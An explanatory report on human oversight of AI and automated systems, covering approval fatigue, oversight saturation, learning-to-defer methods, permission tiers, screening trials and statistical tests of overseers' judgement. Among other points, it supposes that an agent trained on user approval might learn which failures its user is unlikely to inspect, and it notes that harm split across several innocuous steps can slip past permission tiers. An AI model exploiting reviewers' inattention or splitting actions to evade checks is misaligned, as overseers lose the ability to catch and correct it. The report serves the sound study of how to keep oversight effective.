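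Aviation research shows more clearly which skills fade. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand-eye skills remained fairly good, even when seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation flew had more of these problems. This supports a specific version of Bainbridge's worry, because a supervisor depends mainly on the mental skills.

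For people new to a task, the risk is failing to acquire a skill rather than losing one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 mostly junior software developers a programming library that was new to them and randomly allowed half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The experiment measured learning within a single session, so it does not show whether the gap would last. But these developers would need to find faults if their employers later asked them to supervise agents.

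### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues start from the claim that agents need supervision while they run, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. The supervisor is usually the user, who wants the task finished. The user has to follow the agent's reasoning, plans and actions, which appear faster than anyone can read them, and the interface doesn't help because it is built around the agent's processing. So the user approves by habit, and over time also practises the underlying work less and becomes less able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

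Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" feedback loop. Companies often train and evaluate agents using signals such as user approval. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads fluently, and the company counts this as a success, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely. This can happen without any developer intending it. An agent might even learn which failures its user is unlikely to inspect. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not report an agent that has gone through the whole cycle.

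Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations would solve the problem. They respond that people seldom read explanations closely, and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reject this partly because training on human preferences relies on the judgement of the same tired people.

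Anthropic's experiment points to a more difficult objection, that if people are this bad at approving commands, a company could stop asking them. In the product's "auto mode", separate software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic ran this software on the same 1,053 dangerous commands and compared its decisions with the testers'.

| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
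|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The software caught 937 commands, or 89 per cent. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised this only to 943. The software's performance did not change with session length. Anthropic made it the default for many users in August 2026. On this view, Mitchell and colleagues identified the problem correctly but proposed the wrong solution, since breaks and better interfaces would have to improve human review several times over to match existing software.

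This is a strong objection for routine commands, though the evidence comes from the company that sells the product. The testers also had little at stake, and the comparison does not show how many safe commands the software blocked. Anthropic also reports on real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

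The objection is weaker for decisions that depend on what the user wants. Software can recognise a command that wipes a disk more easily than a sensible-looking change that solves the wrong problem. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewers then handle only the hardest cases, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. However, they probably got little practice from routine approvals they clicked through without reading.

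The evidence supports the claim that asking a person to approve a long series of small actions is a poor form of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues' broader claim, that overseeing does lasting damage to a person's judgement, is less certain. The endoscopists and the junior developers used AI to help with their own work and were not supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but these do not measure whether someone can catch an agent's mistake. A convincing test would follow supervisors for months and compare their ability to catch errors with that of similar people who kept doing the work by hand.

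### Oversight saturation

These mechanisms reinforce each other when one person oversees many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents become too fast and too numerous for their overseers to keep up with. Reviewers trust the agents' output too much, repeated requests tire them, and in time they may lose the knowledge they need to judge that output.

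Saturation doesn't always produce a visible backlog. Suppose a developer can spend 40 minutes of each hour reviewing requests from agents. If one agent sends 20 requests an hour, the developer has two minutes for each. If ten agents send 200, the developer can still answer them all by spending 12 seconds on each. The queue stays short either way, so a manager who looks only at the queue will conclude that the developer is coping. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets through.

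This is a problem for the fan-out formula, which takes interaction time as given and so produces a higher fan-out when supervisors rush their checks of the pictures. If the drone company's supervisors began to approve requests after 12 seconds instead of 60, their interaction time would fall to a fifth of a minute. With a neglect time of 29 minutes, the formula would give a fan-out of 146 drones instead of 30.

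Agents that work together add a second difficulty, which Reid and colleagues call oversight illegibility. One agent may plan a task, another carry it out and a third check it, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. A reviewer can read each step, find nothing wrong, and still miss that the second agent misunderstood the first. Extra reading time helps only if the reviewer can work out how the steps fit together.

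An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could have about a third more reviewing to do.

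Reid and colleagues present an analytical framework and do not measure saturation in a working system. The measurements of approval fatigue described above come from people with one agent each, so they show the direction of the effect but not how quickly it grows with ten or fifty agents. Dividing the work differently, for example by sending people only risky or irreversible requests, may avoid some of this fatigue.

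### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on 18 September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

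*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises an account that four anonymous sources gave CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to help write this up in the usual format for military intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already airborne when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and halted the operation. One source said that the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

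Accounts differ on how the error was found. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst at Special Operations Command discovered that the report came from AI, whereas Schuler writes that officials discovered an analyst's mistake. Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how the error was found.

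Keating calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible but goes a little beyond the known facts. The term fits only if other evidence available to the analyst contradicted the chatbot, and nobody has made public what other evidence the analyst had. The analyst may have ignored a contradiction in the manifest, which would be a failure of attention, or may have had nothing to compare the answer with, which would be a lack of information. These problems call for different remedies.

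AI's share of the blame is also unclear. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI existed. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. One case cannot show whether analysts with chatbots produce more false reports than analysts without them, or how many false reports have gone undetected.

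The case shows how a machine's error can pass through several people without any of them reviewing it. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer. The report's recipients saw a familiar format, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources, so they probably had less reason to check for themselves. According to Schuler, different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. A rule requiring human review of every AI-assisted report could have counted the analyst as the reviewer. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the intelligence behind the report, which such a rule does not guarantee.

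## How can work be divided so that people still make the decisions that matter?

A drone supervisor who gets forty requests an hour does not have time to check each one as thoroughly as the check that stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Designers therefore have to choose which decisions go to a person and which the machine makes alone. Their choice also determines how the person's work changes as the system grows.

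### Four designs

The most cautious design requires a person to approve every action before the machine takes it. Suppose each delivery drone takes twelve actions an hour that a supervisor could approve, such as taking off, changing route or descending. A supervisor of twenty drones would then have to approve 240 actions an hour, or one every 15 seconds. The supervisor's work grows in step with the machines' activity, and approval fatigue soon follows. This design suits one machine that does something rare and dangerous.

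When a supervisor approves only selected actions, the machine handles ordinary cases and refers the rest to the supervisor. The drone company works this way, so twenty drones produce only 40 requests an hour, and better software could reduce that number. The weakness is that the supervisor never sees the machine's mistakes in the cases it handles alone.

A supervisor can also command by setting goals or calling plays, which are plans that people prepare in advance and start with one order. In a gust front, the supervisor could call a "storm" play that sends every drone to the nearest depot, instead of answering twenty requests. The OFFSET commanders directed large groups of vehicles similarly. The number of orders then depends more on the number of situations than the number of machines, but one mistaken order affects the whole fleet, and people must foresee a situation to prepare a play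 for it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of research for military uses, considers such methods promising but calls for more research on how they affect people's skills and the team's ability to cope with surprises.

Finally, the machines can act freely while a person monitors them and can stop them. Attention limits how many machines one person can supervise this way, even though the person makes no decisions while all goes well. A supervisor who divides an hour equally among twenty drones can watch each for three minutes, and among a hundred drones, for 36 seconds. A dangerous descent would usually be over before the supervisor looked. The National Academies conclude that keeping people aware of the situation in fast operations like this will take breakthroughs. A stop button is more useful when trouble develops slowly and stopping is safe.

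A company can combine these designs. Its drones could cruise under monitoring, follow a play in storms and wait for approval before landing near people. To choose a design for each part of the job, the company needs to know what the drones and supervisors can each do.

### Coactive design

Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design because they found that assigning each task to either a person or a machine was too simple. The better choice may change with the situation, and a list of who does what leaves out how the two coordinate. Their method includes an interdependence analysis, in which designers fill in a table.

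Designers first break the job into subtasks and list what each one requires, including knowledge, skills, and resources such as time and energy. They then rate how well each party could perform each subtask: alone and reliably, alone but with some errors, only with help, or not at all. They also rate whether the other party's help would be necessary, would make the work faster or more reliable, or would be impossible. They can then swap the roles and repeat the ratings.

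From these ratings, they work out what has to be observable, predictable and directable. If a supervisor can make the drone's check for people more reliable, for instance, the supervisor has to see what the drone sees. For a delivery to a garden, part of the table might look like this:

| Subtask | Drone | Supervisor | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the landing spot | Can do it alone | Can help if the address is wrong | A map of the planned spot, and a way to move it |
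| Check for people | Can do it, with some errors | Can make it more reliable | A current picture of the whole garden |
| Approve a doubtful landing | Lacks the authority | Must do it | A clear statement of what the drone will do after each answer |
| Descend | Can do it alone | Can only interrupt | A stop command, and a known stopping distance |

The second row shows what the method adds. A designer who asked only whether the drone could check for people would answer yes and might leave the supervisor without a picture.

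The ratings can change as the fleet grows because they depend on how quickly a task can be done. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that can fetch a can of soda, but not within 30 seconds. Similarly, a supervisor who can reliably check gardens for ten drones may not be able to do so for twenty. Supervising more than one drone also adds the subtask of choosing which request to answer first. The company should therefore repeat the analysis at the ratio of drones to supervisors it plans to use.

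The method has had some practical success. The team behind it won a 2013 DARPA contest in which 26 teams guided a simulated robot through disaster-response tasks. But the teams also differed in their programmers and software, so we can't tell from the win how much the method contributed. The contest also didn't test one person working with many robots.

### Reusable patterns

Designers can start from the team design patterns that van Diggelen and colleagues used for moral decisions, since these can describe other work too. Each pattern records who does the work, who prepares or supervises it, what triggers a handover, and the known advantages and drawbacks.

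The drone company could keep several patterns for doubtful landings. In "ask and wait", the drone hovers until a supervisor answers, which takes longer with every added drone. In "rule in advance", the drone lands only on fenced pads that a person has already inspected. This scales easily but excludes customers without such a pad. In "call a colleague", the software sends a request to another supervisor when the first one has three waiting, but this helps only if the colleague is not facing the same storm. A pattern is therefore safer to reuse if its description includes the largest workload at which someone has tested it.

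### Escalation spends attention

Every request takes time the supervisor could have spent on another. A request's benefit depends on how likely the machine is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, and how likely the supervisor is to correct it.

Suppose a supervisor has time to review only one of two requests. A drone's proposed detour around a crane has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which would waste ten minutes. Another drone's proposed landing has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, but the error could injure a child. Software that escalates the request most likely to be wrong would send the supervisor the detour rather than the landing.

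Researchers who study "learning to defer" train software to decide which cases to pass to people. Early methods passed on the cases the software was least confident about. Later methods also estimate whether a person would do better, since it doesn't help to pass on a picture that is too dark for anyone to read.

Many of these methods assume that people can take any number of cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add a limit for each person. Their system, DeCCaF, has three parts. One model estimates whether an application for a bank account is fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each fraud analyst is to judge that application correctly. It learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per application. An assigner then divides a whole batch of applications among the analysts and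 the software. In its basic form, it solves this problem:

maximise the sum of P(correct | application, decision-maker) over the batch

with exactly one decision-maker for each application and a set number of applications for each analyst. To take account of harm, the models give more weight in training to errors that cost more.

Considering the whole batch matters because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose Ana would judge a first case correctly 95 per cent of the time and a second 90 per cent, while Ben would do so 90 and 60 per cent of the time. Each has time for one case. If Ana takes the first case because she is better at it, Ben is left with the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.80.

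Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank applications with teams of nine simulated analysts. They report that it reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4 per cent. It clearly outperformed both random assignment and an earlier deferral method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms cost least, it did no better than random assignment. No real analysts took part, so the results show that DeCCaF works if analysts behave as the simulation assumes.

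The method may also be unfair to the best analyst. If the software gives that analyst the hardest cases, their error rate may rise, and a manager may conclude that they have become worse at the job. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and comparing people's performance on those. The drone company would need a similar arrangement if it sent every difficult garden to the same supervisor.

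### Deferring to someone who gets tired

DeCCaF limits how many cases an analyst receives but assumes that the last one gets the same care as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. In their system, FALCON, a simulated person improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

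accuracy after *n* cases = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *k* is its steepness. Each case that the software defers to the person adds one to *n*, which makes the person less accurate on later cases. FALCON learns by trial and error when to defer, while keeping the person's share of cases within set limits.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images. Averaged over all possible divisions of work between person and software, FALCON's accuracy was 74.0 per cent on a set of everyday images, against 71.0 for the best alternative, and 84.1 per cent on images of colon tissue, against 83.2. Dividing the work brought no improvement over giving it all to one side when the simulated people barely tired, but it did better than either the people or the software alone when they tired more.

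The researchers also tested FALCON using a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. FALCON again performed best, but the decision-makers were still simulated. The model leaves out breaks and assumes every case is equally tiring. It also makes a simulated person as likely to err on an easy image as on a hard one, although people are usually asked because a case is hard.

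Applied to the drones, FALCON would send the supervisor fewer requests late in a shift and let the software decide more often. That may improve average accuracy, but it conflicts with the principle that a person decides before anyone is put at risk. A company that has adopted this principle should replace a tired supervisor with a fresh one or fly fewer drones.

### Can asking more often make a system less safe?

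*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies these ideas to software agents by comparing a coding agent that asks its reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. The second agent's reviewer may be clicking "approve" by habit when a dangerous action arrives, even though asking more often appears safer.

To explore this, he labelled 125 possible actions by hand, choosing many that were hard to judge. He considered 42 safe, thought 52 needed approval and wanted 31 blocked. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action above a chosen threshold went to one simulated reviewer, whose reliability followed this formula:

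reliability at review *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

The capacity *C* is the number of reviews a reviewer can do without error. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no errors in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review. From the 65th review onwards, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

A dangerous action can get through if the software doesn't send it to a person for review, or if a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold for review reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

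| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, escalating 64 per cent of actions is safer than escalating all of them. When Turan instead counted every dangerous action that was escalated as caught, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

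He says he assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports the idea that reviewers reject fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on, but those testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A real reviewer may therefore start far below the perfect reliability in the formula.

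People can also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label the 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one only 45.

Even at the safest setting, 42 per cent of dangerous actions get through. A company with these results should improve its software or hire more reviewers before it adjusts the threshold. Under the formula, five people who each reviewed 25 actions would catch every dangerous one. The simulation therefore shows a problem with sending every action to a single person, but it gives no reason to review fewer actions when more people are available.

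### Tiers of confirmation

Agent developers often sort actions into tiers instead of choosing one threshold. Turan's three labels match a common arrangement, in which the agent takes some actions freely, asks before others and may never take the rest. Claude Code's permission rules can also allow an action, require the agent to ask first or deny the action. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order and refused some tasks, such as bank transfers. It had a further tier for sensitive sites such as email, where it required the user to watch it work.

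The tiers work only if they reflect an action's consequences. Deleting a whole folder is harmless if it contains only downloaded packages that the agent can install again. Resetting a project to an earlier version looks less drastic, but can destroy work that exists nowhere else. The most useful questions are usually whether someone can undo the action, whom it could hurt, and whether the person knows something the agent doesn't.

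For the drones, the company might use these tiers:

- A drone may change its route or return to the depot without asking.
- It must ask before it lands in a garden where its software cannot rule out a person.
- It may never land in a school playground during a break.

Someone also has to control who can move an action to a lower tier. Many Claude Code users had written rules broad enough to allow almost any command, which removes most of the protection. Tiers can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might read a customer list, compress it and upload it to a public site, and only the last step would look risky.

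### A division of work tested on patients

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of dividing work between radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard way, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7 per cent of the examinations in this group. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations with scores of 8 or more.

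*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

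| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The new division reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Interval cancers are the most important check, because software that wrongly gave cancers low scores could have caused more of them. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. Gommers and colleagues therefore conclude only that the new division did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, the margin they had set in advance.

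The radiologists often decided against recalling women whom the software had flagged. It rated about 1 per cent of examinations as extra high risk, and the radiologists' instructions were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 per cent.

The design also used people's tendency to miss rare things. Radiologists could see the risk score before they read an examination, because Hernström and colleagues wanted them to be more alert where cancer was more common and to raise fewer false alarms where it was rare.

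The trial has limits as a model for other systems. It used one AI product in one country's screening programme, and most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced. It counted readings rather than hours, so it does not show exactly how much time the hospitals saved. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

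In the trial, a radiologist still read every examination, and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. Under an equivalent rule, the drone company would have one supervisor check each garden landing and a second check the riskiest ones, which would require far more staff than it plans to have. The trial also did not test what would happen if hospitals used the saved time to give each radiologist more examinations per shift.

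### Deciding before seeing the machine's advice

In MASAI, radiologists saw the software's marks only after they had finished reading the images. The idea is that people who form their own view first are less likely to adopt the machine's. But they saw the risk scores from the start, and no group saw the marks immediately, so the trial cannot show whether delaying the marks helped.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept human and machine judgements further apart. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, while the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first readings, but a hospital that keeps both radiologists has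 no fewer of those readings to do.

Experiments that directly tested whether it helps people to decide before seeing a machine's advice have had mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to request it. Overall, people accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might reject them.

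In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Deciding first may therefore keep people from trusting the AI too much but make them overconfident in their own judgment.

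Sánchez also recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI, but presents this as an untested proposal. The evidence justifies a trial of the measure in the control room, but not the assumption that it will work there.

The drone company could hide each drone's proposal until the supervisor had marked any people in the picture. If this lengthened the average answer from 60 to 75 seconds, a supervisor with twenty drones would be busy for 50 minutes an hour instead of 40. If garden landings made up a quarter of requests, hiding proposals only for those would add just two and a half minutes an hour. Whenever the supervisor's judgement differed from the drone's, the supervisor would have to ask for a second opinion or send the drone home.

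## How can a test show that human judgement has been preserved?

Hiding a drone's proposal until the supervisor has marked any people in the picture might improve the supervisor's decisions, and doubling the number of drones might make them worse. The company can find out only by testing how well its supervisors decide.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check oversight under the EU's AI Act. An auditor can use a checklist, asking for instance whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been told about automation bias. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. Such a study costs far more, and its results may not carry over to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest using one when the checklist gives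 no clear answer. In the drone company's case, the checklist gives a clear but misleading answer, because the responses would be the same whether each supervisor oversaw ten drones or twenty.

### What the usual measures miss

A reject button shows only that a supervisor could object. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the mere presence of overseers doesn't guarantee less risk and can create an illusion of control.

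A low workload score may come from a supervisor who has stopped checking. Satisfaction can mislead too, as it did in the experiment with meal ingredients, and so can accuracy. Only one drone proposal in forty is wrong, so a supervisor who approved everything without looking would be right 97.5 per cent of the time.

A test of judgement needs at least two figures. The hit rate (H) is the share of wrong machine decisions that the supervisor corrects, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of right ones that the supervisor overturns. A supervisor can easily improve H alone by rejecting everything, or F alone by approving everything.

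### Seeing better or objecting more

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones (sensitivity) from a general readiness to object (the criterion). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

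Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. A higher sensitivity (d′) is better, and a lower criterion (c) means the person needs less evidence before objecting.

Suppose the company tests its supervisors on landings and then tries two remedies, a stern memo about safety and a clearer picture.

| | Dangerous landings rejected | Safe landings rejected | d′ | c |
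|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 1% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| After the memo | 95% | 6% | 3.20 | −0.05 |
| With the clearer picture instead | 95% | 1% | 3.97 | 0.34 |

Both remedies raise the hit rate by the same amount, but the memo hardly changes sensitivity. It makes supervisors reject more deliveries of every kind, including six times as many safe ones.

To approve at most 1 per cent of dangerous landings and at least 95 per cent of safe ones, as the company requires, supervisors need a d′ of about 3.97. Those with the clearer picture could therefore meet the requirement by objecting a little more readily. Those with only the memo could not, because at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent they would still catch only about 94 per cent of dangerous landings. (The formulas assume a particular shape for people's uncertainty, so they are better for choosing a remedy than for certifying a control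 room.)

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of research on AI assistance. Studies usually report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, but neither figure shows whether an interface has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

How ready to object should a supervisor be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for this as well:

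β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a catch + cost of a miss)]

The supervisor should object when the picture is at least β* times as likely to come from a dangerous proposal as from a safe one. About one request in 240 proposes a dangerous landing, so safe proposals outnumber dangerous ones by 239 to 1. If injuring a child mattered no more than losing a parcel, β* would be 239, and the supervisor should object only on overwhelming evidence. If injuring a child matters a thousand times more, β* falls to 0.24, and the supervisor should reject some landings that are probably safe. Approving more readily as errors become rarer is therefore not always careless, but in this case it would be a mistake.

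*Beyond AI advice* (2026) adds that a tendency to accept advice improves joint accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. However, accuracy counts all errors equally, and a company should not give an error that affects a parcel the same weight as one that injures someone.

### Finding out why supervisors miss errors

A low hit rate alone doesn't show what went wrong. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for noticing a problem: the information must be available, the person must detect it, and the person must interpret it correctly. The person must then be able to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment.

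Testers can use this list to sort the misses. If the picture cut off the child, the drone needs a better camera. If the supervisor never looked at the part of the picture where the child was, they need fewer requests. A supervisor who saw the child but took it for a garden statue needs more training, and one who pressed "reject" after the drone had landed needs a longer time limit.

Testers can measure a supervisor's situation awareness by freezing a simulated shift without warning, blanking the screens and asking which drones are waiting, why, and what each will do next. Wrong answers show that the supervisor has lost track, but right answers don't show that the supervisor would have acted. The interruptions also disturb the work, so testers should run these tests separately from the trials that measure the hit rate. The National Academies mention another measure, the time people need to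 recover control when a system reaches its limits.

Time is easier to measure. For each request, testers compare the time available with the time needed. They should measure the time needed using supervisors who are catching errors, since hurried approvals would make it look too low. A supervisor has two minutes to answer a drone's request, and a careful answer takes about one. The average wait does not show how often a supervisor would have to rush. Under the assumptions of the earlier queueing calculation, a supervisor with ten drones would start on 14 per cent of requests with less than a minute left, rising to 40 per cent with twenty drones.

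### Seeded errors in clinics and airports

Testers need to know which machine decisions are wrong, and the simplest way is to insert the errors themselves. In 2025, Biro and colleagues did this with AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to address each error adequately, so only a quarter to a third of them caught it. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

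This arrangement would have met a checklist requirement for a qualified reviewer for every message. But the patients were fictitious, so the physicians had less reason than usual to be careful. The result also rests on four errors, and other errors might have been easier or harder to spot.

Airports have used seeded errors in daily work for years. Software called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer reports them. Many countries require this software. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who miss too many of the inserted images must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites typical hit rates of 80 to 90 per cent.

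Those rates may overstate how well officers detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers at a European airport rate a sample drawn from 600 such images, and the officers judged 34 per cent to look artificial or to show an unrealistic scenario. In some, the inserted object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. An officer who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding real bombs.

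The drone company should therefore base its seeded errors on real mistakes and near misses, vary them, and check before the test whether experienced supervisors can tell them from real ones. It should also include kinds of errors that have not happened yet, or the test will cover only known problems.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose supervisors really miss a share *p* of wrong decisions. If the trials are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the testers need enough errors to bring this chance down to 5 per cent or less:

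n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 5 per cent, this gives 59 seeded errors without a single miss. Supervisors who really missed 5 per cent would get through such a test less than one time in twenty. Testers can allow some misses if they use more errors:

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
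| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Testing the company's limit of 1 per cent for dangerous landings therefore requires at least 299 seeded errors, and testing the stricter limit of about 0.1 per cent for 1,200 drones would require nearly 3,000.

The no-miss version needs the fewest trials but often fails good supervisors. A team with a true miss rate of only 1 per cent would fail a 59-trial test 45 per cent of the time. With 124 trials and two misses allowed, the same team would pass 87 per cent of the time. Testers must choose the version in advance. If they may repeat a failed test until the team succeeds, a poor team will eventually pass.

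### Why a few people are not enough

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but results from the same person are correlated. Suppose nine in ten supervisors never miss a dangerous landing and the tenth misses half of them, so that the average miss rate is 5 per cent. If the company tests six supervisors chosen at random, there is a 53 per cent chance that all six are people who never miss one. They would catch all 299 seeded errors, and the company would report a miss rate below 1 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Giving the same six supervisors more trials would not correct the estimate.

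The same formula works for people. The company would have to test 29 supervisors to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the careless kind. A company with fewer supervisors can test them all, but the result won't cover anyone it hires later.

Statisticians can also estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how alike one person's results are. If six people share 299 trials and *r* is 0.05, the trials count as only about 87 independent ones. A perfect score would then rule out only miss rates above 3.4 per cent, rather than all those above 1 per cent.

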